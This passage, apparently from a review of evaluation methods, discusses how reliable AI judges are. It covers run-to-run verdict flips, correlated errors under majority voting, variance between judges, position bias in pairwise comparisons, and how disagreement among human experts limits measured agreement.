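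An older experiment, Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), found more instability. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual choice. The responses in each pair were similar in quality and the temperature was at its default of 1, both of which make changes in verdict more likely. The order of the responses also varied between trials, which may have caused some of the changes.

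Random flips in a judge's verdicts reduce its agreement with the labels, just as label flips do. If a judge's usual verdict matches the label on 80% of items and 5% of its verdicts flip at random, its measured agreement falls to 77%. Real flips tend to happen on close calls, where the usual verdict is less likely to match the label, so the loss should be smaller.

Taking more votes from the same judge removes only this random part. When Yang and colleagues took a majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%. The votes' errors were correlated at 0.94 or higher, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Repeatability is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. In Tiwari's study, the judge whose scores had a 0.275 correlation with people's gave 97.3% of responses the same score all three times.

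Scores usually differ more between judges than between runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, they varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in its benchmark scores to some judges scoring higher overall than others. These overall differences matter when a team compares a score with a fixed pass mark, but they cancel when one judge grades every system.

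A judge that favours particular systems does more damage to a ranking. Anand separated this effect from the others in about 350,000 scores, all from AI judges, by splitting the variance into parts due to systems, items, judges and their interactions. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance).

With MT-Bench prompts, a general 0–5 rubric and six current judges, this limit on a single judge's reliability was 0.798, so adding items could never raise it to 0.8. Asking judges to choose between two responses raised the limit to 0.986, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems. In this pairwise format, systems also won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first, and one system won 25 points more often. Relabelling would not reduce this order effect, but evaluators can remove the average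 effect by balancing the order.

Human raters also differ in which systems they favour. Anand compared AI judges with experts on summaries from 16 systems. Relative to the variance between systems, disagreement over which systems to favour was 0.07 to 0.13 among AI judges and 0.34 among experts. Increasing the sample from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised the judges' reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Their agreement with the average of three experts, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

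Disagreement among the experts may explain much of what remains. At 0.34 per expert, the average of three has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.34/3) = 0.90, so a perfect judge's Pearson correlation with it would be about 0.95. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a tau of about 0.79. On this estimate, label noise accounts for around 0.21 of the panel's 0.29 shortfall from perfect agreement, and the judges account for the other 0.08. The split is very uncertain with only 16 systems, and any preference that the judges share with the experts would make the judges' part look too small.
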